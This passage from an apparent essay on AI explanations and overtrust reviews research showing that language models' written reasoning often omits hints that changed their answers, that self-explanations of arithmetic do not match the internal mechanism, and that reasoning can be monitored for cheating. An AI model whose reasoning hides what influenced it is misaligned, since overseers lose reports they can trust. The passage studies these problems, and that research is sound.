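In the same tables, however, a circuit found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on the language task. Someone who did not know that the data mixed two tasks could find one circuit, confirm that it is faithful, and wrongly conclude that the model handles both tasks in the same way.

### How a model describes its own addition

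Language models can also explain themselves, which takes far less work than tracing circuits. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method people learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues found a different calculation inside the model. One group of features estimated the answer at roughly 92. Another worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results gave 95. The researchers found no sign that the model had carried a 1.

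A language model's explanation of how it adds numbers can differ from how its network adds them. One possible explanation is that the model learned the two skills separately. Training on human text taught it to write the explanations that people write, while its method of adding developed as training adjusted the weights to produce correct answers. If so, the model's explanation is mainly evidence of how people describe addition.

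The internal account may not be definitive either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three medium-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The models appear to add by rotation, like a hand moving around a clock. If one full turn stands for ten, then 6 and 9 are 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn, which add up to 1.5 turns and give a last digit of 5. Different models may use different mechanisms, or the rotation may be a lower-level description of something like the memorised table. In either case, researchers who looked inside the models did not find them carrying digits.

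Models have some knowledge of themselves. Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can to some extent predict whether they will answer a question correctly, and Lindsey and colleagues describe primitive "metacognitive" circuits that track what the model knows. But a model can know whether it can do something without knowing how it does it, just as most cyclists know that they can balance but couldn't explain how.

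A good test of introspection would change the model's internal processing without changing the text of the conversation. For instance, researchers could give the model an addition problem, suppress the features that add the last digits, and then ask how it reached its answer. If the model's account changed to match, that would suggest it has some access to its own processing. If the account still described carrying the 1, it would be no better a guide to that processing than a textbook explanation of addition.

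### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model can use this reasoning to reach its answer, which it can't do with an explanation written afterwards. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had written out the sum digit by digit before answering, carrying the 1 might have been part of how it got to 95.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and co-workers at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then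 again with various hints. For each question, all the hints pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The five kinds of hint that added text changed 10,276 answers. Young measured acknowledgement of the hints in two ways. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, reasoning counted as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain key phrases, such as "the professor said", and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

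| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
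| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

In the row about the professor, the result depends heavily on what counts as an admission. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases Claude Sonnet 4 did not classify it as relying on the professor's view. A model's reasoning might mention that an expert favours B and then argue for B as though the expert had made no difference. A reader would know that the hint was there but could easily underestimate its effect.

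The models' acknowledgement rates, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice as high as in the earlier study. Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher figures aren't evidence that models have become more honest. Some failures may also be miscounted, because a model that happened to switch to the hinted answer for another reason would count as influenced, although it had no influence to acknowledge.

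When a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the hint is less likely to have changed the answer, but it still may have. The five hints changed about 34 of every 100 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged this in about 24 of those cases. If the reasoning behind the other 66 answers never relied on the hint, 76 answers have no acknowledgement, and a hint changed 10 of them. A missing acknowledgement therefore lowers the chance that the hint changed the answer from 34% to 13%. It would be less informative for a hint that models seldom acknowledge, such as an answer they supposedly gave earlier.

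People who read only the final answer learn much less than those who also read the reasoning. In a rougher comparison based only on keywords, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of the influenced cases, and the answer in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because the instructions asked them to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. In either case, users who see only the answer often don't learn that the hint influenced it.

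Testing with hints detects only one kind of unfaithfulness. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer would change. A model that gives the same answer anyway probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. The results varied a good deal from task to task, so no single figure can describe how faithful a model's reasoning is.

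The structure of language models gives us reason to expect written reasoning to be informative on hard tasks. Within a single run, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write something down and read it on the next run. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that when a task needs enough sequential steps, some of the working must pass through the text. A multiple-choice question with the answer attached needs no such steps, so hint experiments may make written reasoning look less informative than it is on hard problems.

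A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. Someone checking whether a model cheated on a programming task only needs the reasoning to mention the cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. An admission in the reasoning is therefore worth taking seriously, even when the model's reasoning often omits things.

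Newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to better pre-training and some changes in architecture. If a user asks how a model solved one of these problems, they will get only an explanation written after the answer, as in the 36 + 59 example.

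## Whether explanations reduce overtrust

For an explanation to reduce overtrust, a user has to read it, notice something wrong and reject the output. The attribution for the hospital network's 0.31 estimate, for example, traces a quarter of it to the hour of a blood test. On a busy ward, the doctor may not look at the attribution. If she does, she has to realise that the hour reflects her colleagues' worry, or she will mistake it for one more medical fact. She then has to decide what to believe instead of 0.31, and the attribution doesn't give her a better estimate.

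An explanation can also increase overtrust. If a nurse typed a blood pressure of 59 instead of 95, the attribution would probably show low blood pressure as the main reason for a high estimate, giving the doctor a medically plausible explanation for a wrong answer. She might also take the presence of explanations as a sign that the system is competent, without examining each one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspect that this habit is common, because people dislike the effort of evaluating every explanation.

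### Measuring reliance on right and wrong answers

Most experiments mix correct and incorrect advice and record how often people accept each. A helpful explanation should widen the gap between the two acceptance rates. If it raises both equally, people accept more advice but are no better at telling whether it is correct.

Researchers who ask for an answer both before and after the advice can also measure how far it moved people. With yes/no questions they count switches, and with numerical estimates they calculate:

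weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first values a flat at $600,000, sees a model's estimate of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, they have moved $300,000 across a gap of $400,000, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if they ignored the model and 1 if they adopted its estimate.

Researchers also compare the accuracy of a person working with a model to the accuracy of each alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) use the term complementary performance for cases where the pair is more accurate than either alone. They point out that the pair had not achieved this in earlier studies that credited explanations with improving decisions. In one study, people spotting deceptive reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87%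 of the time. Participants would have done best to accept all of the model's answers, so an explanation that only made them more compliant would have looked like a success.

### Showing people the whole model

If opacity causes overtrust, removing it should help people catch a model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats using a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula and its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of a flat or eight, but every group saw the same predictions for the same flats.

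In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. Yet they followed its predictions for ordinary flats no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version as a black box, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate. They reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

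A formula for estimating flat prices added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it gave an implausibly high price for an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The researchers suspect that the coefficients drew attention away from the flat. When they added a note about its unusual layout, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. Knowing the rule did little to help people who hadn't noticed the three bathrooms. These participants had a more complete explanation than any user of a language model could get, so the result casts doubt on the idea that disclosure alone prevents overtrust.

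### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with models about as accurate as the participants, so that accepting every recommendation would not be the best strategy. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who had the model's help without an explanation were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted were right 88% of the time. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either.

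When the model was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. For the logic questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, so participants saw a competent argument even when the model's answer was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help when the model was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes there themselves and so learned to ignore it.

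Language models give supporting arguments without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictitious model. The model was called Theta, like the one in the companion-video study, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both.

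| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column follows from the other two, because half the answers were wrong. Participants accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

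Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong, so how well justified an answer seemed was no guide to whether to accept it.

Length has a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 301 people estimated the chance that a language model's answer was correct. Longer explanations raised these estimates without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants who saw long explanations rated the right one higher about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Participants who saw only a phrase such as "I am sure that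 the answer is [A]" did so about 57% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% of the time, so they contained information about reliability that was missing from the explanations. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and other models of its time, and newer models may write more revealing explanations.

Explanations may persuade people even when they have little content. Kim and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people found such explanations compelling, and studies of AI in which meaningless explanations increased trust.

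### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations have reduced overreliance in some experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may as well accept the answer.

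Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations reduce overtrust in AI. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, the suggested path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The drawn path didn't reliably reduce overreliance on small and medium mazes, but it did on the largest ones, which were hard to solve alone. Other participants got the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which were laborious to compare with the maze. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. This result also shows that the mere presence of an explanation doesn't always increase trust.

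When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

A maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong. Explanations from language models occasionally make an error similarly easy to see. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of the other explained wrong answers. But only three questions produced contradictions, and the researchers didn't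 assign the contradictions at random, so those answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

Links to sources also make checking easier. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to a bare answer led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't, although those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. All the links were real and most led to accurate pages. Kim and colleagues warn that poor links could simply make an answer look more trustworthy.

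Showing people evidence can also change their trust without changing their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims to evidence in a language model's answers about research papers. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it significantly less. Some may not have had enough time to act on their doubts.

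### Making people think first

Designers can try to make people engage with explanations they might otherwise ignore. Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing.

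When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the explanation at once accepted its choice 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using designs that forced them to think. The forcing designs also raised how often people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without the AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong.

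Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy, either. Across all meals, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. People became more sceptical of good suggestions as well as bad ones.

People also tended to like and trust a design less if they did better with it when the AI was wrong, which gives companies a reason not to use such designs. Forcing seemed to help people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. In the full task, which included finding the best replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

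The experiments on flats provide some evidence that it helps to decide before consulting a model. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they had heard of the model, and those who later saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Making their own estimates may have led them to notice the unusual number of bathrooms before they could be distracted by the formula.

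### Telling users how sure the model is

Statements of uncertainty address overtrust more directly than explanations do, though they don't show how a model reached its answer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people rated an answer much less likely to be right if it began with "I am not sure" than if it began with "I am sure". This helps only if the wording matches the model's reliability. To simulate such a match, the researchers kept only the responses in which the model's internal confidence happened to be high when the wording was confident and low when it was unsure. For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

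Their own answers were no more accurate, however. The multiple-choice questions had four options, and most participants didn't know enough to pick a better answer than the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Ruling out the model's answer still left three options, whereas on a yes/no question it would have left only one. Better-calibrated trust might have been more useful if participants could have looked up the answer or asked an expert.

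Other evidence on confidence statements is less encouraging. Buçinca and colleagues added them to some explanations whenever the AI was unsure, and they made no significant difference. Bansal and colleagues showed the model's confidence to everyone who had its help. Their results therefore suggest that explanations add little to confidence information, but don't show how much that information contributes by itself.

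### Showing the model's reasoning

Some products show users the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how seeing this text affects people who can't easily check the answer. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

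| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this conclusion for the full reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with two-sided arguments.

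The groups were also too small to rank the formats. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference between two groups could easily be chance, and even the difference between the largest and smallest gaps is inconclusive. Two-sided arguments are still worth testing on more people, because people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often, and users don't have to think of the objections.

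### Feeling that one understands

Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation helped participants understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the answers existed, so they contained no record of how DeepSeek R1 had reached them.

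Feeling helped by the reasoning was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. This may be because reasoning that leads to a wrong answer is more often muddled, which readers take as a warning. If so, a summary that tidies up the text could remove a useful clue, but the figures for summaries are too uncertain to show whether it does.

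Kim and colleagues saw the same confusion when they watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them took its responses to be, at least to some extent, explanations of how it had arrived at its answers. The three who strongly rejected this idea all knew a lot about language models. An argument for an answer can look identical to an account of how a model produced it. Since language models supply the argument by default, many users may think they have learned how the model reached its answer when it is as opaque to them as before.

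### When explanations help

An explanation can reduce overtrust if it looks different when the answer is wrong, and if the user can see the difference with less effort than doing the task. The path drawn on a large maze met both conditions. The written directions also contained the error, but finding it took too long. The arguments for wrong answers to the logic questions often had no obvious errors. The user also needs a reason to care about the error and a better option than accepting the answer.

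An explanation can do all of this without being faithful to the model. A path through a wall would expose a wrong answer even if a separate program had drawn it, and a link to a population table is useful however the network produced its answer. The successful interventions mostly made the answer easier to check and left the model as opaque as before. Faithfulness matters when the user asks about the process, for instance whether the hospital's network relied on the hour of a blood test.

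Forced thinking cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points in the meal experiment, and adding links to Theta's bare answers cut it by 10. These figures don't show which works better, because the tasks differed and forced thinking was compared with giving an explanation, while links were compared with giving none. Links can also provide information that users lack, if they click, whereas forced thinking relies on what they already know.

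Persuasive explanations can also improve decisions when people trust a good system too little. Suppose Theta were right 90% of the time and participants accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Participants would be right 63% of the time with bare answers, 69% with sources and 72% with explanations. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. Explanations would lead to better decisions than sources, although they are worse at helping people catch errors, because there would be few errors to catch. People would probably accept more answers from a better model, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a rise in participants' accuracy is not evidence that an explanation has reduced overtrust.

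### From experiments to everyday use

Participants in these experiments know that their task is to judge the answers, while people who use a chatbot at work are usually trying to finish another task. Behavior also depends on the type of study. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on sources in about 64% of cases when they were thinking aloud to a researcher, but in only 26% of cases in the online experiment.

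Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 real exchanges with ChatGPT and other chatbots. In about three-quarters of these, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of those cases. The records don't include clicks, web searches or users who left without replying, so Biswas and Lin couldn't tell how often people checked an answer or whether they caught the errors.

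Answers in these conversations also gave users less to check than Theta's did. Only 1.33% contained a web address, although some links may be missing from the saved records. About 31.9% seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, though perhaps only two-thirds of these actually did. Users were only slightly more likely to ask for support after an answer that expressed uncertainty, and this finding was correlational, not experimental.

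Challenges and requests for support were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, more than 70% of those exchanges contained a question or objection. An average effect from an experiment may therefore not describe users who question nearly everything or those who question almost nothing.

Errors were also far more common in the experiments than many users will find in daily life. Half of the answers were wrong in the studies by Kim and Palod and their colleagues, and a fifth were wrong in the mazes. If each check takes one minute, a user who checks every answer finds an error every five minutes on average when one answer in five is wrong, but only every 50 minutes when one in 50 is wrong. By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people should check less as models improve, unless checks take less effort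 or errors do more harm. A doctor might spend 50 minutes checking drug doses to find one error, but few people would do the same for quiz questions.

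## When trust in an opaque system is justified

A user who checks every answer hardly needs to trust the system. But checking takes time, and the doctor has nothing to check the hospital network's estimate of 0.31 against. If she uses the estimate, she depends on a process she can't follow. Philosophers disagree about what would justify that.

### Reliability without transparency

On one view, a user can justifiably trust an opaque network if she has evidence that it is usually right, even if she doesn't know how it works. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), defend this view for computer simulations and call it computational reliabilism. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso is a reason to expect another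 tomorrow only if it came from a reliable machine rather than by luck from a bad one.

The rule for computers is that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computation produced it. The person doesn't need to know the steps of the computation, so people can be justified in believing the results of a process that is essentially opaque to them.

In Goldman's theory the process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek ask for more. Researchers who call a method reliable must be able to give reasons, which can come from four sources:

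- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program correctly computes the mathematical model. Validation compares the results with the real world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers see whether models built in different ways give the same result.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.*
- *Expert knowledge*, which is rather weak evidence by itself.

These sources have to be reliable too. If a simulation uses a random-number generator whose output isn't random, its results are unreliable however carefully the rest was written. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. The hospital could sensibly stop at a fact that staff can establish without a model, such as how many patients died.

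Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, such as error rates and how well the system performs on unfamiliar data. The second is how well the system fits with established scientific knowledge and practice. The third is scrutiny by other people, who replicate results, run their own tests and debate the findings. Durán leaves open how to weigh these when they conflict, so two hospitals with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether to trust a system.

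A patient also depends on the doctor who uses the network, so an excellent test score for the network is only part of what the patient needs. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) therefore applies the theory to the person and the system together. The evidence then includes whether staff know the system's weaknesses, whether errors are concentrated in particular groups of patients, and whether anyone tells the staff about updates. The paper cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI often did better than people alone but did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working separately.

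### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a network looks for fractures in X-rays. A hospital tests it on X-rays of 300 patients whose fractures doctors have already confirmed or ruled out by other means, and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is:

chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If a network fails on at least 1% of cases of a given kind, the probability that it handles 300 independent cases without a failure is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if it has no failures in 300 such cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. The probability that its failure rate is that low also depends on how common bad networks are, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

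| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

For larger numbers of tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. Nobody has to look inside the network to do this, which is the main attraction of reliabilism.

However, the result depends on which X-rays the hospital tested. If the 300 X-rays came from only ten patients, and the network tends to get either all of a patient's X-rays right or all of them wrong, the hospital has in effect run about ten tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. If only three of 300 patients were children, the failure rate for children could be as high as 63%. The result also applies only to the version the hospital tested, so a retrained network needs a new test. Even a 1% failure rate would mean 500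 errors a year in a hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays annually.

Risk estimates need a different kind of test, because whether one patient dies or recovers can't show that an estimate of 0.31 was wrong. The hospital could find 300 past patients with estimates close to 0.31 and count the deaths. If the estimates were right, it should expect about 93 deaths, and the count should fall between 77 and 109 about 95% of the time. But a network that gave every patient the hospital's average death rate would also pass this kind of test, so the hospital also has to check that patients who died tended to get higher estimates than patients who survived.

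### Accuracy without a link to the world

Durán's main example of an accurate but unjustified system is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's AUROC was 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had originally found a real pattern in the photos.

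Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal. The network performs well technically but fails on scientific fit, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to what researchers know about either.

Asking whether the network fits with criminology is consistent with reliabilism, because Wu and Zhang's test doesn't show that the network would be reliable if anyone used it. Suppose it classifies 95% of each group correctly, and the police try it on 10,000 people, 100 of whom are criminals. It would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the other 9,900 people, so only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals. The labels are also a poor measure of who committed a crime, since they record whom the police wanted or courts convicted. People know to look for these problems because of their background knowledge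 about crime.

According to Doboszewski and Elder's summary in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* argues that scientific understanding is often limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about, rather than by the model's opacity. The face network lacks this evidence, and it shows why Sullivan's argument is plausible. If Wu and Zhang had replaced the network with a short formula that added points for the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes, everyone could follow the formula, but it wouldn't help anyone understand crime better.

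Still, opacity can make link uncertainty harder to reduce. Researchers can't study how the hour of a blood test relates to a patient's risk of dying until they find out that the hospital's network uses the hour. Sullivan's argument works best where scientists already know which features matter.

### Asteroids and black holes

Astronomers could check a model's results when they searched for asteroids in old images from the Hubble telescope. Doboszewski and Elder describe how 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train the model. The model then searched the whole archive and found 2,487 more possible trails, of which the scientists confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the model's opacity doesn't undermine its reliability in this case. But the scientists left almost a third of its finds unconfirmed, so the reliable process is the model followed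 by an expert check. They also can't tell from this check how many trails the model missed.

Black holes are a harder case. The Event Horizon Telescope is a network of radio telescopes around the world that together act like one telescope the size of the Earth. It captures so little of the signal that very different images fit the same data, so software has to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth. The analysis is also slow. The team published its image of the black hole M87* from 2017 data in 2019, but the image from 2018 data didn't appear until 2024. Machine learning could speed up the analysis.

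Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method if they train it on a wide enough range of possibilities, keep track of its biases, and test it where other methods have already given good answers. To trust it beyond what those methods have explored, astronomers need its results to agree with those of independent methods. A network that monitored the black hole M87* for changes, at the resolution of the existing images, could meet these conditions.

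The imaging method PRIMO illustrates a limit on justified trust. It learned patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, then applied them to the 2017 data behind the original image of M87* to produce one about twice as sharp. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on details finer than the telescope can resolve, because no independent method can check them.

PRIMO itself isn't especially opaque. A greater concern is the kind of simulation it learned from, which physicists wrote using known equations. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, astronomers compared many such simulations with eleven facts from observations. None matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran it for longer. The physics might be incomplete, a measurement might be wrong, or the numerical methods might be at fault, and nobody can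 tell which. A network trained on these simulations could learn their errors, and making the network interpretable wouldn't remove them.

The case is good evidence that reliability doesn't always require transparency. It is weaker evidence for the same claim in medicine or lending, because astronomers can wait for a second method to confirm a result, and a blurred image of a black hole doesn't harm anyone.

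### Changed conditions, rare disasters and repairs

Good test results on past cases may not carry over to new ones. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that could estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains, to within about 10%, from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different family of simulations, and because the model is opaque, researchers can't easily tell why. Something similar may have happened with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. According to Durán, only a fraction of its results in South Korea and Denmark matched local doctors' judgement. He takes this as a sign that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another, though a recommendation that differs from local doctors' judgement isn't always wrong.

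A reliabilist can reply that the remedy is more testing, along with software that flags unfamiliar cases. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites philosophers who think such measures are more efficient than explanations, and who regard explanations as a sanity check. But nobody can test for every possible change, and some knowledge of the mechanism helps people choose which ones to test for. If engineers know that the hospital's network uses the hour of the blood test, they will know to test it again when the laboratory changes its schedule, which would otherwise seem irrelevant to the network.

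Rare but severe errors are hard to rule out because doing so takes so many tests. To show that an error happens less than once in a million cases, a hospital would need about three million tests without one. Durán discusses Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses. The machine had no backup to prevent a software fault from causing disaster.

A backup can make up for both missing tests and missing transparency. If a radiation therapy machine's software gives an overdose once in 1,000 treatments, and a separate device that cuts off the beam fails once in 1,000, both fail together once in a million treatments, as long as the failures are unrelated. Supporting those figures takes about 3,000 tests of each part without a failure, instead of three million of the whole machine. However, it is hard to show that the failures are unrelated. And for much of what people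 ask a language model, such as legal advice, there is no separate device to block a harmful answer.

Opacity matters most when something has gone wrong. A hospital that counts failures can tell when to stop using a system, but it needs to know their cause to repair the system. If the cause is a laboratory's switch to different units, engineers can convert the numbers and test the affected cases. If nobody knows the cause, they can only retrain the network and start testing again. Computational reliabilism is an account of when people may believe a system's outputs, and it is compatible with the view that repairing the system takes a different kind of knowledge.

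### People who need to contest a decision

If a lender's system decides correctly for 99% of 20,000 applicants, 200 people get the wrong decision. None of them can tell from the lender's record that they are among the 200.

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes for information about a model. *Justification* concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, which experts have to establish for everyone it will affect. *Recourse* is advice on how to get a better decision next time, and *contestability* is information a person can use to demand a review of a decision already made. Evidence of reliability helps with justification but does little for someone who wants to contest a decision.

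The counterfactual explanations people need to get a better outcome next time are rarely the ones they need to contest a decision. Telling a job applicant "You would have got an interview with one more year of experience" is useful advice. But it may also be true that the applicant would have got an interview if he were white, and a company that chooses which explanation to give can leave that out.

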